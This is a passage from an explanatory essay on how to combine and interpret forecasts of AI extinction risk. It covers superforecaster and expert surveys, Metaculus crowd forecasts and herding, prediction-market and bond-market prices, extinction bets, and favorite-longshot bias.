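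Even the direction of the correction is in doubt. Suppose the basket instead holds 99 fair coins and one with two heads. A forecaster who sees one toss land heads should say 2.0%. If two forecasters each see a different toss of the same coin land heads, the right combined forecast is 3.9%, because both pieces of evidence raise the probability from its starting point of 1%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 would instead lower the forecast from 2.0% to 0.04%. Measuring the correction from the base rate instead of from 50% would fix this, but AI extinction has no base rate. Someone who starts from one in a million will see a crowd forecast of 1% as strong evidence of danger and want to raise it, while someone who starts from 50% will see it as strong evidence of safety and want to lower it.

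### Whose forecasts should count for more?

Weighting forecasts equally requires choosing whether to give equal weight to each person or to each group. The XPT's AI extinction forecasts for 2100 came from 88 superforecasters and 29 experts, so a single median of all 117 would mostly have reflected the superforecasters' views. Averaging the two groups' medians gives 1.7% if the groups count equally and 1.0% if each median is weighted by the size of its group.

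Track records are an obvious basis for weighting forecasts. Alongside its ordinary crowd forecast, Metaculus has calculated the Metaculus prediction, which, according to a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, gives more weight to users with better records and corrects for calibration. In one series of questions, the ordinary crowd forecast implied a 12.2% chance that the human population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, while the Metaculus prediction implied 3.7%. The Metaculus prediction did better than simple methods on resolved questions for some years and then fell behind. Giving more weight to recent forecasts has improved accuracy more reliably. In the analysis of 899 questions, it improved the geometric mean's logarithmic score from 0.410 to 0.370, nearly twice the gain from using the geometric mean instead of the mean. People making newer forecasts can use the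 latest news, though this presumably matters less when the deadline is 2100.

Weighting the XPT's participants by their accuracy would change little, since accuracy on its resolved questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Counting only the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, however, would lower the experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 from 3% to 0.24%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.088%. But the experts' new median is based on five people. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting each other's views. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than judgment.

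There is little evidence for weighting estimates by expertise. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists, and in the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure comes from a comparison that used the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much better individual superforecasters were.

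### Starting from the crowd

Someone with no strong view on a question can gain a lot of accuracy by starting from a crowd's forecast. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the field and the 84th percentile.

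The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, so the mean has a lower error than the average forecaster whenever the forecasts differ. If no catastrophe happens, the five forecasters from the start of this section have an average Brier score of 0.052, while their mean forecast scores 0.015. This is true even if the forecasters know nothing, so the mean can improve on the average forecaster and still be badly wrong.

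A reader can adjust the crowd's forecast for evidence the crowd lacks. Suppose the crowd gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, and the reader has seen test results that are four times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecast should rise to 3.9%. If the results were already public, most of this adjustment would count them twice, because the crowd's forecast would already largely reflect them.

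Copying the crowd's estimate can look like skill. ForecastBench, a benchmark mainly for AI forecasting systems, includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outranked all 442. Its forecasts would be useful to someone who couldn't see the price, but combining them with the price would add no information.

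Copying also makes a crowd less informative than its size suggests. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their mean is as accurate as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent forecasters. With 1,800 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is about five. Doubling the crowd would add almost nothing. Shared reading can produce such a correlation even if nobody copies, but a visible crowd forecast adds to it. This process, in which people move toward the visible forecast and thereby strengthen it, is herding. Someone who privately believes 10%, sees a crowd at 1% and settles halfway between them in log-odds will report 3.2%. Later readers can't tell that answer from an independent belief of 3.2%.

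### Metaculus on extinction

Metaculus' extinction forecasts show how hard it can be to choose a starting point. The site's ordinary crowd forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent answers. The usual reference is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017. In October 2025 its forecast was 1%, with about 1,800 forecasters. A related question, on whether the population will fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100, stood at 33%. Forecasters on the extinction question disagreed widely. In January 2025, when 1,285 people had answered, Metaculus showed a range of 0.1% to 8% around the same 1% median.

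Users have found that such forecasts are hard to reconcile. One compared the extinction forecast, then 0.3%, with the 12.2% forecast for a population fall of more than 95%, which together imply that only one such collapse in forty would end in extinction. Another user replied that this is no contradiction, since a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive. By then the forecasts had moved to 0.5% and 3.5%, which imply one in seven. There is a larger conflict with a question about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when AGI arrives. Its forecasts ranged from 9.3% to 50%, far above the forecast for extinction from any cause, though an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

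Different people answer each question on Metaculus, so the site's forecasts don't represent a single, consistent view. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader inferred from several Metaculus forecasts that the crowd saw little room for a catastrophe from an unknown source. A reply advised against that inference for this reason. The crowds on AI questions can also be very small. Only 66 people had answered *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), a Metaculus question about when the last human would die, which had a median of March 2046.

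The evidence that forecasters herd on these questions is suggestive at best. Metaculus has displayed the crowd's forecast next to the control for entering a new one. Between January and October 2025, the extinction question gained about 500 forecasters, and its median was still 1%. The newcomers could have copied the displayed number, or they could have independently held the same spread of views as earlier forecasters. One very active user believed that one of their comments had moved the crowd's estimate on an existential risk question by about 10%, which suggests that people there do follow each other.

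Metaculus could measure how much newcomers copy the crowd's forecast by hiding it from a random half of them until they had entered their own. If the two halves gave similar medians but the half who saw the crowd's forecast clustered much more tightly around it, much of the apparent agreement would be copying.

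## What can market prices say about AI risk?

Prediction markets let people trade contracts on future events. A contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who gives the event a 10% chance values the contract at about 10 cents. She will buy it for 6 cents or sell it for 15. Trades like hers move the price toward what informed people believe, which is why journalists report a price of 6 cents as "a 6% chance". Contracts about AI seldom meet the conditions for reading prices as probabilities, so economists have also looked for evidence of beliefs about AI in the much larger government bond market.

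### From price to probability

Even in an ideal market, the price is an average of beliefs in which richer traders count for more. Suppose each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption about how much people are willing to stake. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* will then buy *w*(*q* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts at price *p*, or sell if that number is negative. Every purchase needs a seller, so the price settles where these amounts add up to zero:

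*p* = (sum of all *w* × *q*) / (sum of all *w*).

If a trader with $9,000 thinks the probability is 1% and another with $1,000 thinks it is 41%, the price will be 5 cents, although neither of them thinks the probability is 5%.

Fees also make the price a less precise measure of what traders believe. If every trade costs a cent per contract, nobody who puts the chance between 4% and 6% has a reason to trade at 5 cents. Limits on stakes reduce the reward for correcting a price. If the true chance of "yes" is 1%, someone who stakes the maximum of $1,000 on "no" at 95 cents expects to gain $42 before fees, which won't pay for much research.

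Some buyers also want protection more than profit, which can push prices above the actual probability. A hospital might knowingly pay 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a cyberattack with a 3% chance occurs, because the money would arrive when the hospital most needs it. Contracts on extinction would instead be priced too low, because nobody would be left to collect.

When trading is thin, prices stay wrong even when the answer is almost known. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, offer contracts on the cost of renting the chips that run AI models. The research firm Allium counted $4.4 million of trading in these contracts on Kalshi through July 27 and $285,000 on Polymarket (Fortune, 2026). Two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price was typically still about 10% away from the final value.

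Finally, a price depends on how the contract's rules are worded. A Kalshi contract, copied on Longterm Wiki, pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. Stopping one training run for a week over a safety concern would seem to meet that wording, as would shutting down all research. Traders have to guess whether the exchange would count the week-long stop, so the price reflects both the chance of a pause and the chance that the exchange interprets the rule broadly. Kalshi also bars people with material non-public information from trading this contract, which excludes the employees who would know of a pause first.

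### Money tied up until the deadline

Distant deadlines cause a larger problem, because traders may earn more elsewhere than by correcting a wrong price. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster within ten years is 1%, and "yes" costs 5 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 95 cents and has a 99% chance of receiving $1. Her expected return over the ten years is 0.99/0.95 − 1, or 4.2%, which is about 0.4% a year. A bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same 95 cents into $1.41, so she buys the bond, and the price of "yes" stays at five times the true probability.

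The table shows the price "yes" must reach before selling it beats that bond, assuming the true chance is always 1% and the exchange pays no interest on stakes.

| Time until the contract pays | Price of "yes" at which selling beats the bond |
|---|---|
| 1 month | above 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | above 4.8 cents |
| 4 years | above 15 cents |
| 10 years | above 33 cents |

Buying "yes" above 0.7 cents is also a poor investment, because a 1% chance of $1 in ten years is worth only 0.7 cents today. At prices between 0.7 and 33 cents, a well-informed trader who cares only about returns therefore won't trade, and people with other beliefs or motives will set the price. She could still profit sooner by buying "no" and selling early after the "yes" price fell, but that requires other traders to correct the price.

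An exchange can remove most of the cost of locking up money in a bet by paying interest on traders' stakes. Without interest, this cost distorts the prices of unlikely events most, because someone betting against one has to lock up almost a dollar to earn a few cents.

### What traders can bet on

Contracts about AI have become popular, though most concern products and companies. The examples below come from Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*, Struct and PredictMarketCap, which display prices from the exchanges, and from the related questions listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

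| Contract | Where | Price | Volume | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | Kalshi | 29 cents | $810,000 for all deadlines | June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 46 cents | included above | June 2026 |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | Polymarket | 85 cents | $1.8 million | June 2026 |
| More technology layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 | Kalshi | 88 cents | $7.5 million | March 2026 |
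| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold | 7% | play money | September 2024 |

None of the real-money contracts in the table pays out because AI has hurt someone. The layoffs contract comes closest, but it would also pay if high interest rates had caused the layoffs. Polymarket also had $1.8 million of trading on a downturn in the AI industry, which would hurt investors. The contract on safety pauses had attracted only $27,258, while The Information reported bets of nearly $10 million on the release of a single OpenAI model. The examples of markets on AI-caused deaths or damage are on Manifold, including the one that implied a 71% chance of a billion-dollar incident by the end of 2030.

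Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track dangers such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading in total and a median of $82,000 per market. During the 2026 Iran war, energy traders and shipping companies had an obvious use for such prices. Markets on AI harms have no comparable group of customers yet. Much of the exchanges' business is in sports, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten.

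Volume also overstates how much money traders have at stake, because it counts every resale. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026 had a volume of $78,000 in June, close to Asterisk's median. Struct shows that this came from 504 traders making 3,371 trades, or about $23 per trade. It also lists $9,139 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. Fees totaled $71, so they can't have kept many people away.

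Under the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for the outcome. Such AGI contracts are easy to misread as forecasts of the technology. OpenAI could have commercial reasons to announce early or to avoid the term, and another company might reach AGI first. Prices also depend on what traders could earn elsewhere while their money is tied up. A trader who put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 40% had no reason to sell at 46 cents in June 2026, unless the exchange paid her interest, because a 4% bond would have earned more.

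Manifold's extinction markets give traders even weaker incentives. A second version of the question stood at 12% when the first was at 7%, but according to its title, it would resolve as "N/A" in 2027. On Manifold, that cancels all trades and returns the stakes. Traders in the second market could therefore neither gain nor lose from their predictions about 2030, so the 12% is best treated as the result of a small opinion poll.

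### Reading an insurance premium

Insurance puts prices on harms that the exchanges don't list, but a premium for AI liability can be far above the expected loss. Suppose 10,000 firms each want $1 million of cover against damage by an AI model, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 of them and can charge little more than $10,000 per firm. If all the firms use the same model and would all claim at once, the expected loss is unchanged, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in one bad year. If holding the extra capital costs 5% a year, the break-even premium *P* satisfies

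*P* = $10,000 + 0.05 × ($1,000,000 − *P*),

which gives about $57,000. Someone who divided the premium by the cover would infer a 5.7% risk when the true figure is 1%.

An exclusion, a clause by which an insurer refuses to cover AI claims, is even harder to convert into a probability. The insurer may think that claims are likely, but it may also think that many would arrive at once or that it has too few past cases to set a price, and neither of those reasons implies a high probability.

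### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Insurers and exchanges cannot usefully promise money after human extinction, but an optimist can bet against extinction by paying in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan, who considers fears of AI extinction fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Under the terms given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if AI had taken power but left survivors.

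The odds depend on what the $100 could earn in the meantime. If money grows at a real rate *r* (the rate after subtracting inflation) for 13 years, Yudkowsky breaks even when the probability of doom is

*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

The break-even probability is 50% at a real interest rate of zero, 35% at 2% and 27% at 3%. It reaches zero at about 5.5%, because $100 would then grow to $200 without any bet. Caplan therefore described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

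The bet reveals even less about Yudkowsky's beliefs when compared with an ordinary loan. He wouldn't have to repay a bank if the world ended either, so borrowing from Caplan makes sense for him only if other lenders charge more than 5.5% above inflation, however likely he thinks doom is. The sums are also tiny, and Yudkowsky had another motive. According to the terms, he was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

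*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 against $500 on the same date and terms. Doubling in under four years is a real interest rate of more than 19% a year. If savings earn a 2% real return, Colburn breaks even when the probability of doom is about 46%. Caplan says he has never met anyone who feared AI doom and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. This is fair evidence that such people are not nearly certain of doom in 2030. But someone who gives it a 50% chance also has a 50% chance of surviving and owing the money, and most lenders want repayments to begin long before 2030.

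### The interest-rate argument

If everyone expected the world to end soon, everyone would want to borrow and nobody would want to lend, so interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting AI to make everyone rich would have the same effect. People who will soon have plenty gain little from an extra dollar later, so they save less now. The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule,

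*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption. The discount rate *ρ* is how much less people value the future just because it comes later, including the chance that they won't be alive. The elasticity *σ* measures how readily people shift spending between years in return for interest. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth of 1% per person, the real rate is 2%, close to what rich countries had in 2023. If AI raised growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%. Economists' estimates of *σ* run from about 0.2 to 2, and at 2 the real rate would still be 16%.

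Extinction risk raises *ρ*. An annual risk of 5% would raise the real rate from 2% to about 7%. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test can detect only large and fairly near risks. The XPT experts' 3% chance of AI extinction by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 0.04% a year. An investor who accepted that estimate would ask for a real return of 2.04% instead of 2%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005 percentage points, and the 20% from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study would add 0.3 percentage points. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against explosive growth or likely extinction within a couple of decades, but they can't settle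 the disagreement between the XPT's two groups.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected more growth. This supports the first half of the argument when expected growth is a few percent, but the link is untested at 30% because no country has ever had a forecast that high.

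Uncertainty can reverse the effect of growth. When people don't know whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs, they save as a precaution. If growth follows a bell curve with variance *V*, the formula becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − *V*/(2*σ*²).

Suppose expected growth rises from 1% to 5%, but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance is 0.09, and subtracting half the variance gives a real rate of 1% + 5% − 4.5%, or 1.5%. The real rate has fallen from 2% even though people expect more growth.

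Some kinds of growth may also keep money valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add healthy decades to life, an extra dollar may be worth as much to a rich person in 2040 as it is today. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and another for people who care only about being richer than their neighbors. Neither exception applies to extinction risk, which raises the real rate in every model they consider.

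The theory of extinction risk is sound, but it depends on investors acting on their fears. An investor who expects extinction in 2045 can profit from betting on higher rates only if other investors share the fear well before then. Until they do, he loses money each year, much like the trader who corrects a ten-year contract.

Investors in other markets seem to expect more from AI than bond investors do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. In March, Halperin was still discussing why such expectations had not shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's recording *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age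 of Transformative AI* (2026). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over how AI will affect interest rates.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Studying how yields change when AI news arrives avoids having to explain their overall level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The interest-rate argument predicts that yields will rise if investors take a release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and outside experts had early access to some of the models.

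Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years. The fall in yields was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not with a window of 30 days on each side (p = 0.13).

They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus users' median date for general AI moved earlier or later at the time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier (p = 0.007 in the shorter window) and did not change significantly around the other 13. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three removed the statistical significance. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases where the Metaculus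 date moved earlier, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely.

Taken literally, the standard model implies very large changes in belief. Each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that extra money is worthless) by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. If the whole effect came through extreme outcomes, 30 releases would have lowered their annual chance by 2.9 points. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start in November 2022 from an annual chance of at least 2.9%, or about 26% over a decade, which few bond traders can have believed.

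The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also suggest that extinction fears are not the whole explanation. Extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, however, this ratio rose for bonds with nine or more years to maturity.

Yields could fall for other reasons even as investors grow more optimistic about AI. The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of the money and buy bonds, or AI may threaten the wages of households that hold safe assets. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this last explanation, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around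 most of the releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If yields mainly reflected how soon investors expect powerful AI, a strong model of either type should move them in the same direction. The contrast suggests that investors are also reacting to who will earn the profits, which would change yields even if nobody had revised their estimate of the danger from AI.

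## Are unlikely outcomes overpriced, and does that inflate estimates of AI risk?

Bettors tend to lose more per dollar on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) reports that a dollar bet at the racetrack returns 85 cents on average for a favorite at 1/1 odds, but only 63 cents for a longshot at 30/1. A winning dollar at 30/1 pays back $31, so these longshots must win about 2.0% of the time, although their odds imply 3.2%. The favorites win 42.5% of the time, while their odds imply 50%. The track keeps part of every bet, so the odds overstate every horse's chance of winning, but they overstate the longshot's by 59% and the favorite's by only 18%.

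In what economists call longshot bias, bets on unlikely outcomes cost more than their frequency of winning justifies. Most estimates of severe AI risk are small probabilities, so skeptics seem to have a reason to lower them all. Whether they are right depends on how large the bias is and whether it also affects people who state a probability without betting on it.

### Why longshots cost too much

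Some bettors may judge a longshot's chance correctly but pay extra for the possibility of a large win, as lottery players do. Others may misjudge the chance. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks, people give small probabilities too much weight.

Disagreement among traders can also move a price away from their average opinion. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a model in which traders stake all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, a price of 5 cents is consistent with an average probability estimate anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. Longshot buyers may also lose money because the sellers know more.

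Market design can produce this pattern even if no trader makes a mistake. A one-cent fee adds 20% to the cost of a 5-cent contract but about 1% to the cost of a 95-cent one, so longshot buyers lose a larger share of their money on average even if every price equals the true probability. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees alone create a form of longshot bias.

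These explanations have different consequences for surveys. Respondents pay no fee and can't win a jackpot, so only misjudgment would inflate their answers.

Either misjudgment or a taste for risk could make longshots too expensive, so prices on single horses can't distinguish the two. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, therefore looked at compound bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Suppose bettors price a 10% horse as if its chance were 13%, and a 1% horse as if its chance were 2%. An exacta of two 10% steps has a 1% chance of winning. If bettors simply like long odds, they should price it like the 1% horse, at 2%. If they misjudge each step, they should price it at 13% × 13%, or 1.7%. Using a large set of real bets, Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudgment explained the prices better.

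Bürgi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Kalshi. Each trade there has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. Makers and takers both lost money on cheap contracts, though makers lost less. If traders disagreed but were right on average, makers would have profited from takers with extreme views, and would have profited most on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues could match the data only by assuming that the average trader's belief lies 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%.

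### 588 million trades on Polymarket

The largest study of the bias had less clear-cut results. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million Polymarket accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. It defined a longshot as a purchase below 10 cents and calculated its return before fees if held until the question resolved. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. For example, a presidential election is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The average return on longshots depends on whether each dollar, each contract or each event gets equal weight.

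| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% interval | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

The loss per dollar is the largest of the three but also the least certain, since its interval includes zero. Much of the uncertainty comes from contracts bought at 2 cents or less, where one win pays at least fifty times the stake. Without those purchases, the loss per dollar is 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. The evidence is therefore least reliable at the prices most relevant to correcting a 1% estimate of AI risk.

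The way contracts are grouped can change the average return on longshots from a loss to a gain. Suppose, as a simplified example, that longshot buyers gain 40% on the only contract in one event and lose 30% on each of the 30 contracts in another. Counting contracts equally gives an average loss of 28%, because 30 of the 31 contracts lost money. Counting events equally gives an average gain of 5%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found this kind of imbalance on Polymarket.

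| Contracts in the event | Events | Contracts with longshot purchases | Return, counting contracts equally | Return, counting events equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198,231 | 198,231 | −2.3% | −2.3% |
| 2–5 | 23,247 | 79,140 | +39.5% | +47.3% |
| 6–10 | 15,020 | 116,429 | −16.1% | +8.9% |
| 11–25 | 8,106 | 96,123 | −15.4% | +32.3% |
| 26 or more | 1,836 | 86,161 | −34.2% | −11.6% |

Events with six or more contracts make up only 10% of events but 52% of contracts, so their losses dominate an average that counts every contract equally. The return doesn't fall steadily as the number of contracts per event rises, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't claim that adding contracts causes the losses. Weighting by dollars also lowers the average return, from +4.1% to −19.3%, because bettors spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

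An average weighted by dollars is the right measure of how much money longshot buyers lose, but someone reading the price of a single AI contract needs to know how similar contracts have done. A question such as whether AI will cause a billion-dollar incident is often the only contract in its event, and longshots in one-contract events lost only 2.3%. But most of those events were about cryptocurrencies, so they are also a poor guide to AI.

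Results vary just as much by subject. In Politics, bets on longshots lost 16.3% when each contract counted equally and 46.2% when each dollar did, and neither interval includes zero. In Tech, the category closest to AI, they lost 20.7% and 18.9% respectively, but the interval for the second figure runs from a 42.3% loss to a 4.5% gain. In Sports, they made money by both measures, though chance could explain those gains.

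Even the larger losses imply fairly small corrections. If buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 20.7% of their money on average, the contract pays out about 4% of the time. If they lose 46.2%, it pays out about 2.7% of the time. A bias of the size found in Tech could explain very little of the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on AI extinction, even if it had affected only the experts.

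### What the accounts show about causes

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested the explanations by following individual accounts. If a group of thrill-seekers kept longshots expensive, its members should bear most of the losses. Each month, the researchers identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0%, hardly more than the 20.3% lost by everyone else. These results could still fit a mild taste for risk shared by most traders.

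Misjudgment of small chances only partly fits the data. The largest errors were in the middle of the price range, where contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents won about 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Below 10 cents, no error exceeded 0.53 points. Small errors still matter at low prices, since longshot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents and an error of 0.23 points was enough to produce the 19.3% loss. But a general tendency to overrate small chances should also appear in Sports, and it didn't.

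Fees and inexperience don't explain the losses either. Bets on longshots lost money even in markets without reported fees, and the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.6% on them, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced fifth. Buyers who accepted a seller's price lost more than those who posted their own offers and waited, but both groups lost money. No single cause explains all of these losses, so the bias on Polymarket isn't a measure of how much people overstate small probabilities in general.

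### Kalshi and the weather

Losses on Kalshi look much larger. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 contracts up to April 2025, using daily prices from the last ten days before each contract closed. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees. The cost of tying up money for years can't explain losses over such a short period.

Becker (2026), in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, looked at 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, a loss of about 16% before fees. This conflicts less with the 60% figure than it seems to, because that figure covers everything up to 10 cents, including the cheapest contracts. Becker also found an expected loss of 41% on a "yes" bought for 1 cent. In addition, Bürgi and colleagues' sample gives little-traded and popular contracts the same weight, whereas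 a count of trades gives popular contracts more.

Part of the problem on Kalshi may be a preference for "yes" rather than for longshots. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million trades there and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve "no". Becker also attributes the losses to a preference for "yes". Contracts on AI harm usually resolve "yes" if the harm occurs, so this preference would make the harm look too likely. A contract that resolved "yes" if the world avoided the harm would make it look too unlikely, even with the same traders and evidence.

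Professional traders may have had little incentive to correct such prices. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but their returns had a standard deviation of 33%. Even among the most traded tenth of contracts, total volume averaged only about $526,000, too little to attract large investors. The bias looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, perhaps because more experienced traders had arrived.

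In weather markets, likely outcomes can be the overpriced ones. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events on the highest daily temperature in ten cities. Two days before the day's peak, prices overstated the chances of longshots by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before the peak, favorites were overpriced instead, and contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

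Qiu and Qiu also tried to correct the prices with a smooth curve fitted to data from December to May. When they applied it to July's events, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They note that most low and middle prices were already nearly right, so there was little to correct.

### From prices to stated probabilities

If misjudgment causes some of the bias, it could also affect people who only state a probability. The best evidence for this comes from racetracks and from Bürgi and colleagues' model. In that model, with a bias of 9%, the average belief about an event with true probability *π* is

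*π* + 0.09 × (50% − *π*).

The formula predicts an average belief of 22.7% for an event with a true chance of 20%, which is a mild exaggeration. It predicts 5.4% for an event with a true chance of 1%, and 4.5% even for one with no chance. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.38%, so the formula can't describe how they think about tiny risks. Bürgi and colleagues fitted it to returns averaged over ten-cent price ranges, which are too wide to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

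The college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT may also have overstated the risk, since their estimates fell steeply when they answered in odds after seeing examples. But that experiment couldn't show which answer was better.

Tournament forecasts show the opposite of longshot bias. In IARPA's tournament and on GJ Open, outcomes that people rated as very unlikely happened more often than they had forecast. If those forecasters had sold contracts at their stated probabilities, people who bought the longshots would have made large profits. IARPA's choice of questions may explain some of this. It left out events it considered very unlikely, so a forecast near zero was more often a mistake than it would be for a random event.

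People can also underestimate risks whose frequencies are well known. Rodriguez's first guess about deadly bee and wasp stings was at least twenty times too low. The 2.3% chance superforecasters gave AI of winning olympiad gold also looks too low in hindsight, though that is only one outcome.

### Events that have never happened

People may overstate or understate the probability of a rare event depending on how it comes to their attention. If Morris is right that people give a very unlikely event too much weight once someone asks about it, betting contracts should encourage overstatement just as surveys do. Experience often has the opposite effect. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 50 occasions, someone who lives through them all has a 61% chance of never seeing it happen, and may conclude that it doesn't happen at all.

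The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence that an event is improbable, but it makes events such as human extinction easy to treat as impossible. If each year carried the same independent risk, 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above about 4%, at the usual 95% level. The record is even less informative about the years ahead, because for nearly all of that time no AI system was capable of causing a catastrophe.

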